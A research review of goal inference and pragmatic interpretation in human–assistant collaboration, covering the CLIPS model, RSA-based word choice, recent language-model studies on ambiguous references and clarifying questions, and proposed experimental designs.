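CLIPS starts with a model of the human. For each goal *g* that she might have, it computes a policy π that covers both her actions $a^h$ and the assistant's actions $a^r$:

$$\pi(a^h, a^r \mid s) \propto e^{-\beta\, Q_g(s,\, a^h,\, a^r)}$$

Here *s* is the current state of the world, and $Q_g$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after those actions. This is softmax choice with costs in place of utilities, so the exponent has a minus sign. CLIPS estimates the costs by searching ahead from the current state, so it doesn't have to solve the whole task in advance for every goal.

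The modeled human sometimes talks about her plan. At each step, she speaks with a fixed probability. The model then follows her plan several steps ahead, keeps the salient actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and picks a few of them at random to form a command *c*. A language model, prompted with examples of commands and matching sentences, estimates how likely someone with that command in mind would be to say the words *u* that the assistant heard. Adding up over all the commands gives the likelihood of the instruction under the plan:

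$$P(u \mid s, \pi) = \sum_c P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid s, \pi)$$

The language model therefore never decides what the human wants. It only scores how well a sentence fits a command.

Bayes' rule then combines her words with her movements. Without the factors that are the same for every goal, it gives

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{words, actions}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

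where *t* counts the steps and a silent step contributes only the second factor. All goals start out equally likely. The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions, because the human didn't choose them. If it included them, an assistant that had not moved yet would count its own idleness as evidence that she wanted something she could get without help.

Finally, the assistant picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals by their probabilities. This can differ from helping with the most likely goal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the human wants a blue gem and a 40% chance that she wants a green one, and the assistant can open one of two doors:

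| Door | Steps left if she wants blue | Steps left if she wants green | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 20 | 11.6 |
| Right | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |

The left door is better for the more likely goal, but the assistant opens the right one. These numbers are invented, but Tan and colleagues describe a problem with the same form. The human asks for a red door when there are two, and CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

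On the four-item layout, this model gives the same reading as the Imagined We. With the barrier beside the assistant and a rationality parameter of 1, it assigns the red circle a probability of 0.998 after the word "circle".

Tan and colleagues describe CLIPS as an instance of the RSA framework, but it reasons very little about word choice. Its speaker picks what to mention at random, much like the signaler in the joint-utility-only model. If "red" fits two items that are equally far from the speaker, the assistant treats them as equally likely, even when the speaker had a clearer word for one of them.

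### Mazes and household tasks

Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In the maze, the human wants one of four gems, many of them behind locked doors, and each key opens a door of its color. In the household, the human might put three plates on the table and say "Could you get the forks and knives?", leaving the assistant to work out how many to bring.

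The study compared CLIPS with versions that used only her instruction or only her actions, and with a literal assistant. The literal assistant used a language model to match the words to a possible command but had no model of her goal. The version shown here carried out the command with the least effort, for example by opening the nearest blue door. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, also attempted the maze problems, and 100 people each judged 15 of those problems.

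| Method | Probability given to the true goal (maze) | Share of chosen help that was right (maze) | Plan length relative to CLIPS (maze) | Share of chosen help that was right (household) | Plan length relative to CLIPS (household) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
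| Literal assistant | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

The literal assistant received the same instructions as the instruction-only version but did not interpret them through a joint plan. In the maze, the share of correct help was 0.65 for the literal assistant and 0.90 for the instruction-only version. The two also used different language models, so the plan may not account for the whole gap. There was no such gain in the household, because the instructions were unclear about quantities, which often had to be inferred from the human's actions, such as putting three plates on the table when three forks were needed.

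CLIPS also matched people's judgments closely, with a correlation of 0.93 for the human's goal and 0.96 for the best way to help. Receivers' choices in the grid-world study matched joint utility much less closely, probably because the tasks differed. In the maze, a wrong key often can't open the door, and people saw where the human was heading. On the grid, receivers had to notice that one partner was a few steps closer.

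The figures for plan length are weaker evidence about real use because the human in those tests was simulated. She followed a joint plan to her goal unless the assistant was clearly not doing the same, so she behaved as CLIPS expected. The 100 participants watched her and interpreted her instruction, but none gave instructions of their own.

### What has followed since 2024

GPT-4V gave the true gem a probability of 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Some later results were better. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems with human judgments on two-player mazes of the same kind. The judgments of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, had a correlation of 0.81 with people's, while GPT-4o's had 0.36. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), GPT-4o did about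 as well as people on a similar task once its prompt included worked examples. Researchers can therefore no longer justify explicit planning by saying that language models fail at these puzzles.

Ying and colleagues' own system, LIRAS, automates some of the work that CLIPS requires people to do by hand. A language model reads a description of the game and writes its rules, the possible goals and the possible action costs in a formal planning language. LIRAS then uses a planner and Bayes' rule for the inference. On the two-player mazes, it reached a correlation of 0.78, about the same as o3. In a single-player version where one key opened every door of its color, LIRAS reached 0.75 and o3 only 0.52, but LIRAS did not clearly outperform o3 under two other unusual rules. When the researchers kept the formal model but had the language model do the inference, the correlation on the two-player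 mazes fell to 0.53. LIRAS still needs someone to state the rules in full, and it only judges what players want, without helping them.

Explicit inference is also slow, because the planner has to consider many goals at every step. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do the inference in one pass. The model proposes several goals with probabilities and is rewarded when a planner or a language model rates the person's actions as likely under those goals, so nobody has to label what the person wanted. In simulated tasks, the resulting helper sped up the main agent by 24.5% on a grid and 19.1% in a household. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, run without extended reasoning, gave no speedup on the grid because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around.

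Zhang and colleagues also tested the household helper with 12 people. It made them 19.7% faster, compared with 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the simulations, the speedup was only 10.3% when the helper kept just its best guess about the goal, instead of 19.1%, which supports the decision in CLIPS to keep considering every possible goal. However, these helpers only watched and never received an instruction.

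Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, added pragmatic reasoning that CLIPS lacks. In CLIPS, the human moves only to get the task done. If two moves are equally good for the task whatever her goal, her choice between them reveals nothing about that goal. But a human who knows that the robot is watching could use the choice as a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games in which a robot that expects such signals learns the goal in a single step, while the performance of standard methods of inferring goals from behavior has an upper limit. They demonstrated this in a simple block-building task, and the benefit depends on the human actually choosing her moves to inform the robot.

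### Working out what messages mean

CLIPS relies on a language model for the meanings of words. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, asked whether an observer could learn an unknown language by assuming that its users act rationally for a shared reward. A speaker sees a goal square on a grid and sends a code. The listener sees his own position and the code, then walks to the goal. The observer sees the code and the sequence of moves, but not the position of the goal or the listener.

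Suppose the grid has four rows and four columns, and after one code the listener moves right, right and up. He would not walk into a wall or take a detour, so he must have ended in the two right columns and the top three rows, which leaves 6 of the 16 squares for the goal. If he later hears the same code and moves left and then down, the goal can't be in the rightmost column or the top row, and only two squares remain.

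Cope and McBurney trained a neural network to make this kind of inference on a grid of 25 squares. It found the right square for 12 goals, chose a neighboring square for another 12, and was two steps off for the last. This is much better than guessing, which would be right for one goal in 25, but Cope and McBurney call the results preliminary. The test also favored the network, because the listener's moves came from the same policy that the network used to interpret them. If the observer's set of rational policies leaves out the one the partners follow, the inference fails.

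The experiment doesn't cover ambiguous signals either. Each goal had its own code, and the speaker and listener had no shared view, so a code's meaning could not depend on context the way the meaning of "circle" does on the grid.

### When a partner's message may be wrong

In the models so far, the signaler knows the target. Robots that watch a scene from different places can't count on that. Jian (2026), in *Where Do You Mean?*, a paper from November 2026, proposes that each robot treat a teammate's message as uncertain evidence. A robot with a belief $b(x)$ about the location *x* of an object updates it after a message as follows:

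$$b_{new}(x) \propto b(x)\,\big[\kappa L(x) + (1-\kappa)\,U(x)\big]^{\alpha}$$

Here $L(x)$ measures how well the message fits the location, $U(x)$ is a flat alternative in case the message is uninformative, and κ is the sender's reliability. The exponent α is lower for messages that repeat earlier evidence. It is unrelated to the rationality parameter.

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that an object is left of a tree, and a teammate says it is on the right. If the teammate's reliability is 0.8 and α is 1, the bracket is 0.1 for the left and 0.9 for the right, so the robot ends up 50% sure of each side. With an α of 0.5, it would still be 75% sure of the left. With a reliability of 1, it would be certain that the object is on the right.

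Each robot then compares acting, telling a teammate something, asking a question and staying silent, and chooses the option with the highest expected net return for the team. It therefore chooses between walking and speaking in a single decision, as in the repaired RSA model.

The paper contains no results for this method. Simulated robots completed two deliveries in a scripted run, and the environment and controllers passed 59 software tests, but Jian has not yet added the belief and dialogue components. The planned experiment will use at least 50 matched scenes per condition and compare the method with robots that always share what they see, always ask, or ask whenever their uncertainty passes a threshold.

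### Keeping "do it myself" among the alternatives

An assistant should consider why the human gave an instruction instead of doing the task themselves. Adding the option to act directly to Yun and colleagues' RSA model corrected its prediction. CLIPS gets the same benefit from its joint plans, because humans rarely give an instruction when the plan has them doing the work.

However, the inference should be weaker than the formula makes it. Adults often ask children for things within the adults' own reach, and many of the grid-world receivers didn't draw the inference at all. Suppose that one time in ten, the human asks for whatever she wants regardless of distance. In the four-item layout, the probability that she wants the red circle when she says "circle" then falls from 0.998 to 0.91. This allowance makes little difference when the assistant is right, and it makes the assistant much readier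 to revise its interpretation when it is wrong.

The human's silence could also be informative. CLIPS assumes she is equally likely to speak under every plan, so the assistant can't infer anything about her plan from the fact that she hasn't asked for help. In Khani and colleagues' game, people drew conclusions from what a partner had chosen not to do. A designer could let the assistant draw similar conclusions from silence by changing the model so that speech is more likely under plans that need the assistant.

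### Estimating the cost of each partner's effort

People who share a task usually minimize the pair's total effort, as the ball-dragging experiments showed, so an assistant needs to estimate both partners' effort. Weighting the two equally is a doubtful starting point when one partner is a machine, because the human may not care how far the machine walks.

In the four-item layout with the barrier beside the assistant, the purple circle is 10 steps from the assistant and 4 from the human. If both count every step equally, she fetches that circle herself. If she counts a robot's step as only a tenth of her own, sending the assistant counts as 1 step instead of 4, so she says "circle" and means the purple one. An assistant that assumes she counts all steps equally would be 99.8% sure, wrongly, that she means the red one, and would have no reason to check.

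An assistant that treats each assumption as equally likely does better. At a rationality parameter of 1, it assigns the red circle a probability of 68%, which accounts for the possibility that it is mistaken. CLIPS allows for this in principle, since its prior can include uncertainty about costs as well as goals. LIRAS shows that a machine can also estimate costs from behavior. It used an astronaut's routes across different terrains to estimate how costly she found each terrain, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with people's. OpenAI's o3 reached 0.80, so this step doesn't necessarily require a planner.

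### Learning one person's strategy

Most of the grid-world receivers stuck to a single strategy, but different people had different ones. Signalers may be just as varied, although nobody has shown this yet. A single rationality parameter can't represent such differences, because it describes how carefully a person chooses and not what she takes into account. The assistant can instead average over several strategies *k*:

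$$P(g \mid u) \propto P(g) \sum_k P(k)\, P(u \mid g, k)$$

Whenever the assistant learns what the human meant, it can update $P(k)$. Suppose one kind of person asks for something beside her 10% of the time and another kind does so 50% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, two such requests in a row make it 96% likely that the human is the second kind, so the assistant should stop ruling out nearby items.

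The strategies don't all have to involve planning. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) treats a person's routine as a short program and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each candidate program is, given what the person does. If someone always asks for the plates first, such a program could predict their requests better than a planning model based on reasons for the order.

### When a question is worth its cost

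CLIPS never asks questions. Its rule for choosing actions assumes the goal will be known after the next step, so information has no value in the calculation. Tan and colleagues list clarifying questions as future work.

How much a question is worth depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If $C(a, g)$ is the cost of action *a* when the goal is *g*, then the most that a perfectly informative answer can save is

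$$V = \min_a \sum_g P(g)\,C(a,g) \;-\; \sum_g P(g)\,\min_a C(a,g)$$

The first part is the expected cost of the best action now, and the second is the expected cost of choosing after hearing the answer. Suppose two keys are equally likely to be the right one. If a wrong choice adds one step, the answer saves half a step on average. If a wrong choice adds eight, the answer saves four. If asking is as much of a burden as taking one step, the assistant should ask only in the second case, although it is equally uncertain in both.

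The best-tested recent system uses a simpler rule. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that starts from a vague wish such as "I want a quick Italian dinner" and watches what the person does. It asks a question when

$$-\sum_g P(g) \ln P(g) \;>\; C_q(t)\, \ln n$$

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty, and *n* is the number of plausible goals. The interruption cost $C_q(t)$ is highest just after a question and then declines, which keeps the robot from asking too often.

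In 967 simulated meals, this robot averaged 4.90 mistakes per meal without questions and 4.10 with them. With questions and a larger language model, it averaged 3.12. It asked roughly two questions per meal. The other methods made between 11 and 14 mistakes. Questions raised the share of steps at which the robot's best guess was right from 57.5% to 75.2%, but with the same small model they cut mistakes by only 16%. One likely reason is that entropy reflects every difference between goals, including those that don't affect what the robot should do next. If two pasta dishes start with boiling water, the robot can put off asking about the sauce.

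Two systems come closer to the cost-based rule. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) averages the reward for answering immediately across the possible interpretations, weighted by their probability, and compares the result with the value of asking. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) assigns an explicit penalty to each question in human-robot planning and compares its method with robots that never ask and robots that ask about everything.

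### Goals she doesn't have and words she meant literally

Expected costs protect an assistant only against mistakes it has considered. CLIPS chooses among a fixed list of goals whose probabilities always add to 1, so if the human wants something that isn't on the list, the assistant can still become almost certain of a goal she doesn't have. The kitchen robot avoids a fixed list by having a language model propose goals as the meal proceeds, but it assumes the person's goal never changes. It can also get the plan wrong when the goal is roughly right. In one of three trials with real people, a participant who wanted "something quick" began a smoothie, and the robot started blending before it had fetched all the ingredients.

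A joint plan makes such errors more consequential because it leads the assistant to do more than the human asked. In one maze problem, the human asks for a single red key but needs two to reach her gem, and CLIPS brings both. This helps if CLIPS has inferred the right gem. If she wanted only one key, the second trip is wasted, and in a kitchen or a workshop the extra action may be hard to undo. When comparing plans, the assistant should therefore account for how hard each action is to reverse, which would favor steps that are useful for several goals or easy to undo.

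The same behavior is a fault when the human expects a literal reading, as people may well do with machines. When Mayn and Demberg told participants that messages came from a simple computer program, the participants interpreted them literally. A person who thinks of her assistant as a simple program will choose words without relying on it to infer anything more. In the four-item layout, with the barrier beside the assistant, she might say "red" for the red circle simply because the circle is red. An assistant that reasons about the other words she could have used would conclude that she meant the red square. This is the mismatch in reasoning depth that hurt the simulated pairs of Stacy and colleagues. CLIPS would leave the two items tied if she was equally far from both, so inferring little from her choice of words is an advantage here.

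A designer can handle this by including a literal speaker among the strategies the assistant considers. Instructions with more detail than the plan requires, such as "just the one red key by the door", would then count as evidence that the speaker means exactly what she says.

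## How language models handle ambiguous signals from a partner

CLIPS uses a planner to reason about the partner, but an assistant built from a language model alone has to do that reasoning itself. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the larger models interpreted words well, but models often failed to detect that a description fitted several things and seldom asked which one was meant. No published study appears to have tested a current language model with the barrier design or the Conflict design, so nobody knows whether these models use joint utility.

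### Sending a clear signal and acting on one

In *Belief Without Behavior* (August 2026), Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf tested whether language models can guide a partner and follow one. Two agents run by the same model, a signaler and a receiver, face each other in a simulated room with two boxes. One box holds a reward, and only the signaler knows which. Over ten rounds, both agents can move, turn and show facial expressions, and in every third round the receiver asks a question and the signaler answers. At the end, the box nearer to the receiver opens.

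In the cooperative condition, the signaler gains when the receiver gets the reward. In the competitive condition, she gains when he gets the empty box. The researchers also told her either to act on her own preferences or to consider what he would believe. A competitive signaler who ignores the receiver's beliefs should walk to the reward and reveal its location, so only one who considers them should mislead him. Each model played 50 trials in each of the four combinations of condition and instruction.

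Separate scores for the signaler's movement, her gaze and the receiver's final choice show where a pair fails. Movement and gaze each score 1 if they always point to the reward, −1 if they always point to the other box and 0 if they have no consistent direction. The receiver's final choice scores 1 if it always matches her signals and −1 if it always goes against them.

| Model | As signaler | As receiver |
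|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 14B | Clear movement and gaze, less so when competing | Did not follow the signals |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Clear movement when competing (0.82 and 0.72), weaker gaze | Did not follow the signals |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B | Some gaze toward the reward (0.50 in one cooperative condition), little directed movement | Did not follow the signals |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Turned toward a box without walking to it | Mostly went to a favorite box |
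| InternVL3.5 8B | Weak movement (0.04) and gaze (0.12) in one cooperative condition | Mostly went to a favorite box |
| InternVL3.5 4B, Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | Not among the clear signalers | Choices unrelated to the reward's location |
| InternVL3.5 2B | Wandered | Choices unrelated to the reward's location |
| InternVL3.5 1B | Drifted to its own right | Did the same, so ended up at the opposite box |
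| LLaVA 7B and 13B, Qwen3-VL 2B | Hardly moved | Usually reached neither box |
| PCM-LLM | Near-perfect movement and gaze | Followed honest signals (0.90 in one condition), misled by deceptive ones (−0.44) |

PCM-LLM was the only system that succeeded in both roles. It uses a hand-built module for beliefs and actions and a language model for conversation. Its receiver found the reward in 90% and 84% of cooperative trials. Yan and colleagues suggest that an explicit link between belief and action may be enough for such tasks. However, they also developed PCM-LLM, and the other models were given the scene in PCM-LLM's notation, a list of preferences and coordinates. One model stood still because it interpreted a 50% preference for its partner as neutral, when it was meant to be moderately positive.

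Some failures were steering errors. One signaler decided to move toward the light box on her left but then chose "right forward". In a cooperative trial with Qwen3-VL 8B, the signaler said outright that the light box held the treasure, but the receiver still stepped toward the dark one. When a receiver can't act on a plain statement, we learn little about how he interprets subtler signals. Trials in which the experimenter names the box would show how much of the problem is due to navigation.

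Neither removing the images nor training on good examples solved the problem. Replacing the image with a blank one raised InternVL3.5 8B's movement score from 0.04 to 0.56 in one cooperative condition, so the original image seems to have interfered with its movements, but the pair's overall results hardly changed. Training the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL to imitate PCM-LLM's actions made their cooperative results worse. The study tested only open models with at most 15 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models. It also included no human players.

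### Word choice and interpretation

An RSA signaler leaves out words that take effort and add no information. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, include unnecessary details in their descriptions in reference games and still often fail to identify the target. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) cites a comparison of human and AI pairs in which the models did not shorten their descriptions over time or reuse ones that had worked. An RSA speaker for whom words take effort would behave differently, but neither finding is a test of the probabilities that RSA assigns to particular words.

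Models had trouble interpreting signals about unfamiliar objects. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and Boyce (2025) gave people and open models descriptions from games in which players repeatedly identify the same abstract pictures. Without relevant earlier turns, the models did better than chance but much worse than people.

The most detailed evidence comes from a puzzle task in which a person who could see a target pattern told a model which of 24 pieces to place. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (September 2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley replayed conversations from this task to test GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and separately asked each model how likely every piece was to be the intended one.

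The models became less certain as the wording became vaguer. From the most detailed instructions to the vaguest, their error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of their beliefs rose from 1.29 (equivalent to an even split among about four pieces) to 2.77 (an even split among 16).

Adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50%, but entropy rose by at most 0.19 at each of the two steps from a distinct board to a confusable one. For comparison, a literal listener's entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 when a word fits two pieces instead of one. The models usually still favored a single piece, but sometimes switched to a look-alike with almost the same confidence.

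This is a problem for RSA as an account of how these models interpret words, because RSA's pragmatic listener starts from every item that fits the words. Trouble perceiving the pictures doesn't fully explain the result, since the favorite changed on 38% of turns with pictures and 46% with written descriptions of the pieces. But the look-alikes did not necessarily fit every instruction, so the comparison with a literal listener is only approximate.

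### Adding an RSA layer

An RSA layer makes a model consider how a listener would understand a phrase before choosing it. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested this in September 2025 with a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as "hot" to "cold". The model first proposes 32 clues. The layer then reweights each clue *s* for the target number *t*:

$$P(s \mid t) \propto P_{speaker}(s \mid t)\,P_{listener}(t \mid s)$$

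Both probabilities come from language models. Suppose the model proposes "jeans" six times as often as "novella", but the listener gives the target number ten times as much probability after "novella" as after "jeans". The layer then favors "novella" by 10 to 6. In one real example, the target was 60 on a scale from "short" to "long". Qwen3 32B's own clue was "jeans", which led people to guess 84 on average. With the layer, it chose "novella", and they guessed 49.

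The next table shows the average distance between the listener's guess and the target for clues from Qwen3 32B and from people:

| Listener | Direct clue | Direct, with RSA | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, with RSA | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

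The layer helped with every listener, but people got only about half the benefit that Qwen3 got from its own clues. The model's best clues beat human ones when Qwen3 was the listener but lost to them when people were. One would expect this from a layer that picks clues for a simulated listener that shares the speaker's quirks. A developer who tests such a system only against another copy of the model will overestimate how well people understand it.

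The layer did not significantly improve the models' accuracy in interpreting clues. The study also tested Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and the strongest were already close to human accuracy. They also tended to concentrate probability on a few numbers, which leaves Bayes' rule little to adjust. The look-alike pieces in the puzzle task suggest the same limitation, because a layer can't restore an interpretation that the underlying model has already ruled out.

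RSA also needs a list of alternative words, which modelers used to write by hand. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) generates the alternatives flexibly and reports promising initial results from three case studies. A list of words would not be enough for the barrier design, because the important alternative there is an action, walking.

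### RSA in shared tasks

Tests of RSA in longer exchanges have not yet shown whether it helps language models work with a partner. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a cooperative game for language models in which the speaker reveals one feature of the target per turn and the listener lists the objects that could still be the target. They win when only the target is left. On the four-item layout, the speaker could say "red" and then "circle", so a second turn would remove the ambiguity that partners limited to one word must resolve from distances.

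The best evidence from a shared task with human partners comes from an RSA planner rather than a language model. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, 114 people watched 24 changing readings from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. One assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose. The planner said only "battery low" when it expected the listener to know which drone was meant. Full alerts took 1.5 to 3 times as long to say as short ones.

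People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones and detected more problems with the planner's help, but the planner also chose which problems to mention, so brevity may not explain the whole gain. The benefit was largest when people knew least about the coming problems, and in those cases the planner alerted them to more problems that were new to them. Earlier simulations had predicted the largest benefit for people who already knew most.

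### Using a partner's costs and abilities

Saad and colleagues come closest to testing whether models use the division of labor. In one of their 20 key-and-door scenarios, one red key is within reach and another is behind a blue door. The human is already heading for the blue key when she says "Can you go get the red key?", so the assistant should bring the accessible red key and let her open both doors. Only 56% of people worked out what she wanted, the lowest share in any scenario.

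Across all scenarios, people identified the goal 80% of the time. With nearly the same instructions, GPT-4o identified it 50% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 60% and Gemma-3-27B 5%. A prompt with seven worked examples and advice to consider the human's mental state raised the models' scores to 85%, 80% and 30%, respectively. The models can therefore use information about the human's mental state when a prompt tells them to. But these scores don't show whether the models compared the partners' distances, because the human's movements also gave clues to her goal.

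A language model that does well at a shared task may still predict its partner poorly. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (October 2026), DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest success rate of four models controlling robots in collaborative tasks. Yet in the baseline condition it correctly predicted the type of its partner's next action only 27.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for a model with 8 billion parameters. A model could therefore plan its own part well but misjudge what its partner would do without help, which it needs as a comparison when calculating joint utility.

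### When models ask questions

In the puzzle task with pictures, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 placed its questions reasonably well, asking on 22.3% of the turns where the original model had chosen the wrong piece and 11.1% of those where the original model had chosen correctly. The other two models asked too rarely to show a pattern.

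Silence matters because the human may not notice the mistake. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns and asked whether they would accept the model's move:

| What the model told them | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Its original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
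| The same, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

A working assistant can't use the third method, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add doubt. The fourth is feasible but made people reject many correct moves. Describing the chosen piece is more useful for now. It lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without affecting acceptance of correct ones, and it didn't require identifying the wrong moves beforehand.

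Asking for clarification more often isn't always better. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares models with people in recorded Minecraft building tasks. In 16 places, an instruction referred ambiguously to something in the scene, such as "the red end". The human builders asked about none of them. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in five and DeepSeek-R1 8B in three, but both models had been told to ask whenever something might be unclear. People often built something first and then asked "like that?", which is sensible when a block is easy to move.

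Models may also continue when they have no readable task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (June 2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let models either act or ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop, three simulated environments. It could still see its earlier steps, which may sometimes have revealed the task. Because the results differ so much between environments, a single clarification rate describes a model poorly.

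### Running the barrier and Conflict designs

A first test would give models the original layouts in both roles, with a scripted partner so that one agent's mistakes can't hide the other's. The signaler would choose between saying a word and walking, and the receiver would choose an item. Moving the barrier in the four-item layout should turn a strong preference for "circle" into a tie, so a model that always favors shape words could pass before the move but not after it.

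A mirrored layout would produce a full reversal. Suppose the target is the red circle, 12 steps from the signaler, and every item is 4 steps from the receiver. A barrier on the signaler's side puts either the purple circle or the red square 2 steps from her and the other 10 steps away. The common rules then predict different words:

| Rule the signaler follows | Purple circle near her | Red square near her |
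|---|---|---|
| Basic RSA | Either word | Either word |
| The acting RSA of Yun and colleagues | Either word | Either word |
| Expects the receiver to go to the nearest match | Either word | Either word |
| Prefers shape words | "Circle" | "Circle" |
| Joint utility, or RSA with walking as an alternative | "Circle" | "Red" |

The Conflict design can include a similar reversal for receivers. In the earlier example, where "green" fits a triangle and a square, reasoning about words favors the green triangle wherever the items are. Joint utility favors the green square when the triangle is near the signaler, and the triangle when the square is near her. A receiver who merely avoids items near the signaler would switch too. To distinguish this rule from joint utility, some layouts should put both green items closer to the receiver than to the signaler, say both 3 steps from him, but 5 and 9 steps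 from her. Joint utility then rules out neither item, but the avoidance rule still favors the one 9 steps from her.

Each layout should appear as a picture and as text with the distances written out. In the puzzle task, text raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 52.9% to 66.0% and GPT-5's from 58.4% to 71.7%, so using only pictures would make it hard to tell poor vision from poor reasoning. Receivers should name an item instead of steering toward it, which avoids the left-right errors in the two-box game. Prompting the model to think about its partner's effort would give away the strategy, so that prompt should be tested in a separate condition.

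The receiver could also have the option to ask a question, which would take one step. In the four-item layout, after the signal "circle", an answer is worth 4 steps when the barrier is beside the signaler and nothing when it is beside the receiver. A model that uses joint utility should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second.

The test needs many different layouts, because asking one model the same question a hundred times would only measure its consistency on one grid. About 100 layouts for each barrier position would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one Yun and colleagues found in students on Simple trials.
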